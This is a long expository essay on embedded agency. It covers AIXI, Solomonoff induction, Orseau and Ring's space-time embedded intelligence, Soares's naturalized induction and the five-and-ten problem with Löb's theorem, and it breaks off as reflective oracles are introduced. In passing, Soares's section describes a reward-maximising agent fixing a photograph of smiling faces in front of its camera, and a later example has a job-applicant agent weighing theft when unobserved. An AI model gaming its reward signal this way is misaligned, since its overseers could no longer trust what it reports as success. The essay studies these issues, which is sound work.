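# Is embedded agency one formal problem or several?

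## Agents that are part of the world they act on

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they model and act on. People, robots and programs running on hardware are all agents of this kind. The usual mathematical theory of rational agents instead places the agent outside its environment, with one channel for observations and another for actions. Many of the theory's definitions and proofs depend on that separation.

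Most discussion of the subject starts from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then working on the theory of agents. They first released it in 2018 as a series of posts beginning with *Embedded Agents*, and followed with a paper version in early 2019. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, they substantially updated all versions in August 2020. Before the problem had this name, Nate Soares had tried to formalise two parts of it in a technical report described in MIRI's *New report* (2015): how an agent can infer from its senses a universe that contains and computes it, and how it can learn to achieve goals there.

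### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the subject with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the entire game in his head. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every candidate in his head and rule out those that don't match the screen. He always knows how each candidate would respond to any button presses, so he is only ever unsure which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain.

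"Embedded Agency" uses the example of Emmy, an agent who is inside the environment she is trying to optimise and has no controller for acting on it from outside. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, so there is no obvious function she could use to compare the results of different actions. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete model of even one way the world might be, let alone all of them. And she can change how she thinks, for better or worse.

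Conway's Game of Life gives a version of Emmy's situation without the psychology. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so some finite patch of cells can carry out an agent's computations, and that patch is always smaller than the grid. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the game as an example of a world that can contain agents in this sense. The agent's memory is a set of cells, its decisions are changes in cells, and all of these cells follow the same rule as the rest of the grid.

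### AIXI, the theory of Alexei

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a good mathematical account of how Alexei works. It combines two older theories, as Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers prediction when those probabilities are unknown.

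The interaction runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The record of actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a function from histories to actions, in other words a complete rule for what to do after anything that might have happened. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits AIXI's policy into one line. In slightly more compact notation it is:

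$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\,\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ stands for all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the percepts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum selects the programs that, given the actions, output exactly the percepts seen so far followed by some imagined future percepts. Each such program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The square bracket is the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at cycle $m$.

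The alternating maxima and sums represent planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum represents AIXI choosing the best action available at that step. They must alternate in time order because later actions can depend on earlier percepts, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

In a toy case, AIXI has one cycle left, two actions (left and right) and only two programs that still fit the history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and a 12-bit program gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Left scores $1\times2^{-10}$, which equals $4\times2^{-12}$, and right scores $3\times2^{-12}$, so AIXI goes left. If the 12-bit program gave 5 for right instead of 3, AIXI would go right. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that no longer match the history. If it went right with more cycles to come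 and received no reward, the 12-bit program would drop out of the sum for good.

The weights come from the Solomonoff prior. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data have come in, and Solomonoff's idea was to get one by feeding a universal machine with coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, and the prior probability of a string $x$ is the total over all programs $p$ whose output starts with $x$:

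$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a string of zeros. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes six. After ten zeros, the prior therefore seems to favour another zero, which is what most people would bet on. But Neth points out that program length depends on the programming language, and on some universal machines the zeros-then-ones program is shorter. Priors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, but the formula doesn't determine AIXI's early behaviour until someone chooses the machine $U$.

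An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which its prior gives positive probability. AIXI's class includes every computable environment and, in the version that Leike and Hutter (2015) analyse in *On the Computability of AIXI*, also environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the class. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically work well only if realizability holds, and that the assumption is weak for a class this large.

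Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee when a computable process generates the data. If a predictor that already knows the process makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E+O(\sqrt{E})$. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the corresponding result for actions, which is that no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI need not be the best agent in each environment. Demski and Garrabrant call this result fairly trivial, since Hutter more or less defined AIXI as the agent that maximises that average.

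### Where the agent stands outside

An ordinary computer could run any computable environment in the sum, given enough time, but it could not run AIXI. Computing AIXI's weights exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever output the right string. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify all of them.

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, which is hard to establish. Another is that, in the version with an infinite future, the standard definition of value conditions on the agent surviving forever. An agent is limit-computable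 if it uses a different definition of value and accepts being within some small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

AIXI does not belong to its own hypothesis class, which matters for embedded agency because its hypotheses therefore include no world that contains an AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI is at a higher level of incomputability than the environments it considers. This is a problem even if we set aside the physics of agents, because two agents that try to predict each other each need a hypothesis that contains the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for abandoning what it calls decoupled agency.

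The formula also shows this separation, since the actions $a_1..a_m$ are free inputs to $U$. No program $q$ assigns them a probability or can change how AIXI chooses them. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

Hutter once imagined putting an AIXI "brain" into ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with part of its reward tied to its battery level. In the formula, a flat battery can appear only on the percept side, as poor rewards or as an end to percepts. In the robot, it stops the computation that was doing the choosing. (Hutter does describe AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", but there the word means only that the agent exchanges actions and percepts with it.)

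Demski and Garrabrant worry that AIXI explains rational behaviour using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They aren't objecting that nobody can run it, and they compare their position to that of a computer science theorist whose abstract model a programmer dismisses as intractable. An approximation to AIXI would be an approximate answer to Alexei's problem, but Emmy also faces problems that Alexei doesn't.

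### Four features, four subproblems

Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent differs from a dualistic one, and use them to split the subject into four subproblems. Roughly one subproblem goes with each feature:

- An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. Decision theory, in this setting, is the problem of what it means to choose the best action when there is no given function from actions to outcomes to maximise.
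- It is smaller than its environment. Embedded world-models is the problem of making good models of the world, from a point of view inside it, that fit in an agent much smaller than that world.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself. Robust delegation is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals.
- It consists of parts similar to those of the environment. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against the whole.

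"Embedded Agency" warns against treating the features of embedded agents as separate from one another. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts to rearrange. An environment sufficiently larger than the agent might also contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's output channel ends, since the copies make the same decisions.

The features do not always occur together, though. The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues define are always smaller than their world and made of the same cells. Yet if the cells bordering such an agent's internal state are exactly its input cells, the agent has clean channels and is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary policy interacting with a partially observable environment.

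Demski and Garrabrant insist that the four are not separate problems and describe them as subproblems of "the same unified concept". They also describe their paper as an informal survey of obstacles, and it does not state the unified concept mathematically. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Embedded Agency*, by Pace and Noosphere89, describes an attempt to tie many core confusions into a single picture and says that the agenda is not fully formalised.

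One line of mathematics specifies Alexei's possible worlds, what the agent can do in them and what counts as doing well. It is precise enough that people have proved theorems about it and corrected one another's mistakes. Can anyone write such a line for Emmy that includes all four subproblems, or does "embedded agency" name several confusions that each need their own formal statement?

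## What a single formal problem statement must contain

Calling embedded agency one problem could mean that its difficulties have a common source, that a single formal statement covers them, or that a single solution would deal with them all. Difficulties with a common source may still need separate formal statements, and a single statement may cover difficulties that need separate solutions.

For example, suppose someone puts a 20 °C thermometer with the heat capacity of 5 grams of water into 100 grams of water at 80 °C. They settle at about 77.1 °C. Any difficulty here comes from the instrument being part of the system it measures, but "how hot was the water?", "how hot is it now?" and "which thermometer should we build?" are different problems. The reading of 77.1 °C answers the second question correctly but not the first. The design question can be stated as one precise problem and still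 need more than one instrument to solve it. If the task is to measure every liquid between −100 °C and 1,500 °C to within a tenth of a degree, mercury freezes at the cold end, and an engineer would probably end up with several instruments.

Demski and Garrabrant mostly claim that the problems of embedded agency have a common source. They describe embedded agency as "a central mystery" with "sub-mysteries" that offer ways to attack it. The problems could have a common source even if each one needed its own mathematics.

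### Five things to fix

The nearest thing to a published standard for such statements comes from Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. To describe an agent's performance formally, he writes, we have to decide what counts as a possible environment, how to score the agent in each one, and which probability distribution over environments to use. That is enough for dualistic agents, because everyone already agrees that the agent is a function sitting outside the environment. It isn't enough for embedded ones. The longer yardstick below is this reference's own, and other people might reasonably draw it differently. A formal problem statement must fix:

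1. the class of worlds, and how much weight each world gets;
2. what in a world counts as the agent;
3. the score;
4. which agents are admissible, and with what memory and computing time;
5. who does the choosing, which could be the agent picking an action or somebody else picking a program for it.

The statement must also be non-trivial, meaning that some admissible agents provably fail. Otherwise we could claim to have solved embedded agency by using a criterion that every agent meets.

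Cole Wyeth argues in *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory* that leaving the fifth item open causes a good deal of confusion. He separates theories of the best action, of the best policy when other parts of the world may be able to read that policy, and of the best agent to build. He thinks some disputes between rival decision theories arise because each side is answering a different one of these questions.

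### What a complete statement looks like

AIXI is an agent, so strictly speaking it is a proposed solution rather than a problem. Solomonoff and Hutter both introduced their problems by describing the ideal solver, while Soares states those problems directly.

In Solomonoff's induction problem, an environment is any Turing machine that writes out a string of bits. Each turn, the agent sees the bits so far and gives a probability that the next one is a 1. Its score for that turn is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, so a confident correct prediction scores close to zero and a confident mistake scores far below zero. Its final score is the sum over all environments, with the same weights $2^{-\ell}$ as in AIXI's formula.

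Suppose there are only two environments. One writes 1s forever and takes 2 bits to specify, so it has weight 1/4. The other writes 0s forever and takes 4 bits, so it has weight 1/16. Over three turns, using natural logarithms, a predictor that always assigns 50% to each bit has a weighted log score of about −0.65. One that always assigns 90% to a 1 scores about −0.51. A third predictor is Solomonoff induction restricted to these two hypotheses. It starts by assigning 80% to a 1, because the environment of 1s has four times the weight, and becomes certain after seeing one bit. It scores about −0.16, the best of the three.

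Hutter's interaction problem adds actions. Soares states it with a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007:

$$\mathrm{LH}(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,R_M(A)$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $M$ is an environment, $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of $M$ in bits, and $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ collects in $M$. The sum includes only environments where the total reward stays between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does. The problem is to find agents with a high LH score.

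This problem statement meets every requirement. The worlds are computable environments weighted by simplicity. The agent is a function from what it has seen to what it does, and it isn't in any of the worlds. The score is total reward. Any function is admissible, however hard it is to compute. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes that AIXI's criterion doesn't account for the agent's own computation.

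AIXI gets the same expected reward whether it picks its actions one at a time or a mathematician picks a whole policy for it in advance, provided both plan to the same fixed end date. This is because the environment responds only to actions and has no access to the policy behind them. Embedded agents lack this guarantee, which is why the fifth item is on the list.

The statement is also non-trivial. In the previous section's toy case, an agent that goes right scores less than AIXI by a definite amount. A statement this precise can even be used to show where AIXI fails. Soares imagines a version of AIXI that always plans $h$ steps ahead, and a button that subtracts 1 point when pressed, adds 10 points $h$ steps later and subtracts 100 on the step after that. Because this AIXI never looks far enough ahead to count the 100-point loss, it presses the button forever once it has learned how the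 button works, losing a net 91 points each time.

A problem statement can be complete and unambiguous but still describe a different problem from the one the agent faces. This happens in the case that concerns Meulemans and colleagues, where the environment contains a second AIXI.

### Putting the program in the world

The first serious candidate for a formal problem statement about embedded agents, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), predates the term "embedded agency". It defines intelligence for agents that their environment computes, can modify and can destroy. The definition is built in stages, each of which removes some of the separation between agent and world.

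Orseau and Ring begin by combining Legg's measure with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality. Russell proposed looking for the best program for a particular machine, instead of the best function anyone could write down. The program runs for a short time on each turn, and if it hasn't produced an action in that time, the machine outputs a default one. In the combined version, the agent has a fixed amount of memory and number of computing steps per turn. On each turn it outputs an action and the program it will run on the next turn, so it can rewrite itself. The agent is still outside the world, and nothing in the world can change its memory.

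The next stage is space embedding, which moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that actually runs, which may be different. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. A computer outside the world, possibly an infinitely powerful one, still does the agent's calculations.

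Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to all others. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. Every agent would fail a problem statement that required this, which would make it about as useless as one that every agent passed, so the score has to be some kind of average across environments.

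In the final stage, space-time embedding, the environment also runs the program. There is no longer any need for a separate time limit, because the agent gets whatever computation the world gives it. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent but otherwise works like any other memory. Another picture is the Game of Life, where the agent begins as a square patch of cells. Their final definition is:

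$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

The string $\pi_1$ is the program that somebody places in the world, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. At each later step $t$, $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state of that part, given its states so far. The utility function $u$ gives each history a value between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$, which add up to 1, set how much each step counts. The best agent is the program in $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ that leads to the highest expected weighted sum of these values.

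The length limit applies only to the initial program. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to use. The agent can grow later if the world allows it. Because only finitely many programs fit under the limit, at least one must have the highest score, but this doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent with a "heart", a pattern of cells inside it. The utility is 1 while the pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it. The following numbers are invented to fit that example.

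Suppose only four steps count, with a weight of 1/4 each, and $\rho$ gives an 80% chance of a quiet world and a 20% chance of a world with a glider on its way. Three programs fit within the length limit of 64 bits, at one bit per cell. The first is a bare heart. The second is a heart behind a wall. The wall stops gliders but slowly breaks up, and its debris destroys the heart on the last step in either world. The third has a lookout that is meant to calculate a glider's path and move the heart aside. The world runs this calculation too slowly for it to finish in time, and the lookout's extra cells carry the collision to the heart one step sooner.

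| Program | Steps survived, quiet world | Steps survived, glider world | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare heart | 4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Heart with wall | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Heart with lookout | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |

The bare heart wins with a value of $0.8\times1+0.2\times\tfrac14=0.85$. A lookout with a ready-made table of escape routes might survive all four steps in both worlds and score 1, but it isn't admissible if it needs 90 bits.

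Orseau and Ring's definition meets these requirements well. The distribution $\rho$ covers the possible worlds, $u$ and $\gamma$ give the score, and $\tilde l$ and the world's own physics determine the resources. In the example, some programs provably do worse than others. Orseau and Ring are also unusually explicit about who does the choosing. They say that "genuine choice" belongs to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, because the agent's decisions are just computations that the environment carries out on its bits.

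The definition is weakest on what counts as the agent, which it identifies exactly at the start but only loosely afterwards. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear, and that $\pi_t$ is then better understood as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function depends on, which can be the whole environment. They list "who is the agent?" and "what does it mean for an agent to die?" as questions that can now be discussed formally, but do not answer them.

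All four of Demski and Garrabrant's subproblems are implicit in this formula. The score depends on everything that happens later in the scored part of the world, so an agent's value falls if it builds a successor with different goals, if one of its parts turns against the rest, or if it models the world badly. An embedded agent also changes the world by calculating the consequences of its actions. The formula doesn't specify how the agent should deal with this self-reference, an issue Orseau and Ring say they circumvent. They compare the values of whole programs, and the best program deals with self-reference to whatever extent increases its value in its environment.

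But the difficulty returns when someone tries to write a good program. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that use formal logic within Orseau and Ring's framework and treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one naive design, faulty reasoning lets the agent put off an important task forever. So a single statement can cover several difficulties without making any of them easier, much as in the thermometer case.

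### Does the definition need someone outside the world?

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence through "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside" and selects an agent to place in the environment. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to work out how to think. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for embedded agents, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian probability gives dualistic agents.

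The natural reply is that a problem statement may take the outside view even if the agent can't, just as an examiner can mark an exam with an answer key that the candidates never see. In Solomonoff's problem, the score depends on bits that the predictor doesn't know yet and on environments that it will never meet, and nobody considers that a defect. Demski and Garrabrant also don't object to AIXI on the grounds that nobody can run it, so they shouldn't object much to the designer's superhuman abilities.

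I think this reply answers the complaint that the definition isn't a legitimate statement. It is less convincing against a related argument about decision problems in general. We usually test a decision theory by describing a situation and trying out different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that to do this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, "which is most of the work!"

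Orseau and Ring's $\pi_1$ is a hole of this kind. The formula contains a function from initial programs to values, which someone maximises. That person is in Alexei's situation, except that they make only one move, at the beginning, and then leave. Orseau and Ring remark that the programmers are themselves part of the environment, but the formula doesn't describe how such programmers should reason.

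AIXI doesn't have this gap, because its formula is both a criterion of success and a procedure. If we ignore that nobody can compute it, the agent that scores best is the one that carries out the maximisation. In Orseau and Ring's definition, the agent may never maximise anything, and the bare heart doesn't. The definition specifies precisely what it would be for Emmy to do well, but not how she should think.

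How serious a failing that is depends on what we wanted from a formal statement. The statement seems fine as a test of other people's proposals, but as a replacement for AIXI it lacks about half of what made AIXI interesting.

### Does it assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter say that the most extreme version of space-time embedding "seems to capture all problems of embeddedness" but makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

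Wyeth gives his reasons at more length in *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful?*. One is that the best string of bits to place in a world probably depends on the details of the machine that runs that world, and the best agent in the Game of Life would probably be different again. He sees no reason for the choice of machine to stop mattering as the agent gains experience, the way it does in pure prediction. An agent that is strongest on average over all worlds may not work in ours at all, just as the best program for one computer may not run on another with a different operating system. He makes the same criticism of Russell's approach. He also notes that space-time embedding doesn't seem to have inspired any algorithms. Evolutionary search inside a physics simulator is perhaps the closest, and it has fallen well behind other methods.

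In the heart example, changing the speed of computation or the frequency of gliders can change which program scores best, even though the three programs stay the same. If the world ran the lookout's calculation fast enough to finish before the glider arrived, the lookout would survive all four steps in both worlds and score 1. If gliders turned up half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the wall would score highest, with 0.75 against 0.625 for the bare heart and 0.5 for the lookout.

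AIXI has some of this problem too. Wyeth concedes that a sufficiently bad choice of universal machine can matter for AIXI, and that the known guarantees that it learns to act well require a narrower class of environments. But AIXI survives its mistakes because nothing in the environment can stop it from learning, whereas a program placed in the wrong physics may not last long enough to learn anything.

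It is also unclear whether the formula measures intelligence, as Orseau and Ring say it does. Wyeth points out in his essay on action, policy and agent theories that the best thing to build may not be smart. If the world is about to flood, it might be a boat, and averaged over all universes, it might be best to build nothing. The winner in the heart example is a lump of cells that calculates nothing. Orseau and Ring would presumably answer that cleverness helps more in harder worlds, and they do say that the heart's agent may need sophisticated behaviour if the length limit is generous enough. That is plausible, but it depends on the choice of $\rho$ and $u$, and the definition does not guarantee it.

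The definition is still a formal problem statement, but it is more like a template for one, with blanks for $\rho$, $u$, $\gamma$ and $\tilde l$. Nearly everything we would like to know about good agents depends on how those blanks are filled in. Lewandowski and colleagues also use worlds like the Game of Life, but they score an agent on what they call interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past experience. A motionless heart would do badly on that score and very well on Orseau and Ring's, so the same worlds can give very different problems.

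Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about the most important unspecified term, $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. They say it could be a universal distribution adjusted for everything we know, or an accurate model of the real world. Soares objects in a footnote that their description needs a distribution that already contains our beliefs about the environment, so it explains little about how an agent inside the world could arrive at such beliefs.

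### Soares's two unfinished statements

Soares tries to fill in the missing parts by starting from the two dualistic problems and asking what each becomes when the agent is inside the world. He calls the results the naturalized induction problem and the naturalized interaction problem. He acknowledges that he doesn't arrive at a formula for either, but he describes specifically where each attempt gets stuck.

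The first difficulty in formalizing naturalized induction is choosing the class of worlds. Most Turing machines don't contain the agent's algorithm, so it would be odd to test the agent on all of them. We could restrict the class to machines that embed the algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". The class should also contain the real world. Physics now appears computable to any desired precision, but it once appeared Newtonian, and Soares doesn't want a theory of learning that assumes current physics.

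The score is also unclear. Solomonoff's predictor can only predict, but an embedded one could build a new sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it isn't obvious whether it should get credit for either. Even with a class and a score, someone still has to define a simplicity prior over "possible realities".

Soares also explains why we can't just make Solomonoff induction smaller. Suppose a version considers only machines below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. It must simulate many of these machines, so it runs for more than $t$ steps per turn. Any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn, so it has excluded all such worlds and assigns zero probability to its own existence. For example, if $t=1{,}000$ and there are fifty candidate machines, simulating each for the full 1,000 steps would take 50,000 steps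 per turn, and raising $t$ would raise that number too.

He illustrates interaction with the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it means reversing a hash (a function designed to be hard to run backwards), which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys everything inside if the agent gets too hot. No environment in Hutter's problem can represent this game, because those environments respond only to the agent's actions and not to the computation it used to choose them.

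Orseau and Ring's formula can represent it, since the agent's computation is an event in the world like any other. A program that takes a single prize gets 1, and one that tries to reverse the hash by brute force overheats and gets 0. If $\rho$ contains only one particular box, the best program has the answer already written into it and gets all 10. Soares warns that, in the dualistic case, scoring agents on a single environment similarly favours those that have it hard-coded, so the problem would hardly be one of learning. If $\rho$ instead contains a thousand equally likely boxes with different hashes, a program that stores one answer and tries only that gets $10/1000=0.01$ prizes on average, which is worse than taking the single prize.

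Still, this replaces Soares's question with another one. Soares wants to know what the agent in front of the box could have done. If the agent and its world are deterministic, he has to explain what it means to ask what would happen if the part labelled "agent" output something that it doesn't. Orseau and Ring instead compare the agent with other programs that somebody could have put in its place. That comparison is useful to a designer but may not be to an agent already in the world.

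Soares's last obstacle concerns how agents are scored, and it would remain even if they had perfectly clean input and output channels. Hutter's agents maximise a reward they observe. If the reward depends on smiling faces in a video feed, a high-scoring agent will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there. To score what actually happens, we must be able to inspect the world itself.

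Soares uses diamond as an example because it sounds easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But a world in the class is a Turing machine with a history, and nothing on its tape is labeled "carbon". Someone has to find the atoms in it, even if it runs on quantum mechanics or on some physics that nobody has discovered yet, where "atom" may be only a rough description. Soares calls this problem ontology identification and treats it as the final step in formally specifying what a real agent faces.

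He did expect the work to end in a single specification. A measure derived from the naturalized interaction problem, he writes, would fully characterise the problem of an agent that pursues goals from within a universe. Orseau and Ring's utility function $u$ allows the kind of score he wants, because it can depend on the whole environment. They mention counting the live cells in the entire Game of Life as one possible utility function. That function is easy to write down because live cells are basic elements of that world, but nobody knows how to write one that measures the amount of diamond.

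## Self-reference and reflective oracles

Soares's question about what a deterministic agent could have done arises even when the agent is choosing between two banknotes and has no hash to reverse and nothing left to learn about the world. A related difficulty appears when two agents try to predict each other. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015, handle mutual prediction very well if computing power is unlimited, but they do little to resolve the banknote problem.

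### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and cares only about how much money it gets. It should obviously take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show how easily a reasoner that seems sensible goes wrong once it knows enough about itself.

A standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it is deterministic and knows its own source code, it therefore knows which note it will take. Suppose that is the five. Write $A$ for the note it takes and $U$ for the money it gets. To work out what the ten would have been worth, it needs a conditional probability:

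$$P(U=10\mid A=10)=\frac{P(A=10\text{ and }U=10)}{P(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

This is undefined, so the agent has nothing to compare the five with.

An agent that uses logic instead of probability doesn't have to divide by zero, but it can do something stranger. Take these two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
Universe U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

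Agent A():
    for a long time, look for a proof of any statement like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
    where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if one turns up with x > y, return 5
    if none does, return 10
```

The agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives whichever it picks. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. If it searches for long enough, it always finds a proof and takes the $5, even though $10 is more.

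The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" in some formal system strong enough to reason about proofs. Then:

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\;\to\;\Box P$$

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$ itself. We might have hoped that a reliable system could prove "if this is provable, it's true" about any statement at all. Löb's theorem limits this to statements that the system can already prove. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. (The same theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons the way it does, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.)

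Now let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument goes:

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, this is the kind of proof the agent is looking for, so the agent takes the five.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the other half of $P$ is true as well.
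4. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. This is simple reasoning about two short programs, so the agent's formal system can do it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though nothing in it is false. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" is also true and provable, and the two statements are compatible only because the agent never takes the ten. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent's mistake makes its belief true.

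The agent above is slightly contrived, because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer design would search for proofs of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action according to the first proof it found. In this universe, that agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we rewrite the universe as a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the genuine proof gets longer but the spurious one hardly does, so the shortest proof is spurious again.

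Orseau and Ring's definition gives a higher score to a program that just returns 10 than to one that searches for proofs and returns 5. But as with Soares's Heating Up game, this helps only whoever is choosing the program.

### Uncertainty and experiments

No physical agent can be certain of what it will do, if only because its hardware may fail. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the agent can still reason badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left path and would only go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Using invented numbers, suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent but −100 to a damaged one. The agent's expected value given that it goes right is now well defined, but it is −100. So the agent goes left and never learns that the right path was better.

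An agent can also find spurious proofs when it is uncertain which problem it faces. If it is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can apply the same argument to the case where it does.

A better idea is to make the agent try every action occasionally, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat its ordinary decisions as a separate case and ignore what it learned from exploring. One suitable rule is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. An agent that faces similar problems often enough can then learn realistic values for its options, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that this works in many cases.

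Their counterexample is an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a good judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. Stealing might go well as a rare experiment, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If the agent concludes from this that it should steal whenever it can, the interviewer will see that and won't hire it. The agent's mistake is to use the results of stealing unpredictably to judge a policy of stealing, which the interviewer can foresee.

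Demski and Garrabrant are bothered that we can't write down what makes the right comparison right even when everything about this world is known, not that intelligent machines might one day pick up the wrong banknote. People somehow manage the comparison. Someone who knows she will take the ten and tries to imagine taking the five may conclude something absurd, such as that she must have gone blind, but this does no harm because she still thinks taking the five would be worse. A formal agent, however, can take the five because of an absurd belief about the ten.

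### Two agents that predict each other

An agent can run into self-reference just by thinking about another agent that is thinking about it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate this in *Reflective Oracles* with matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

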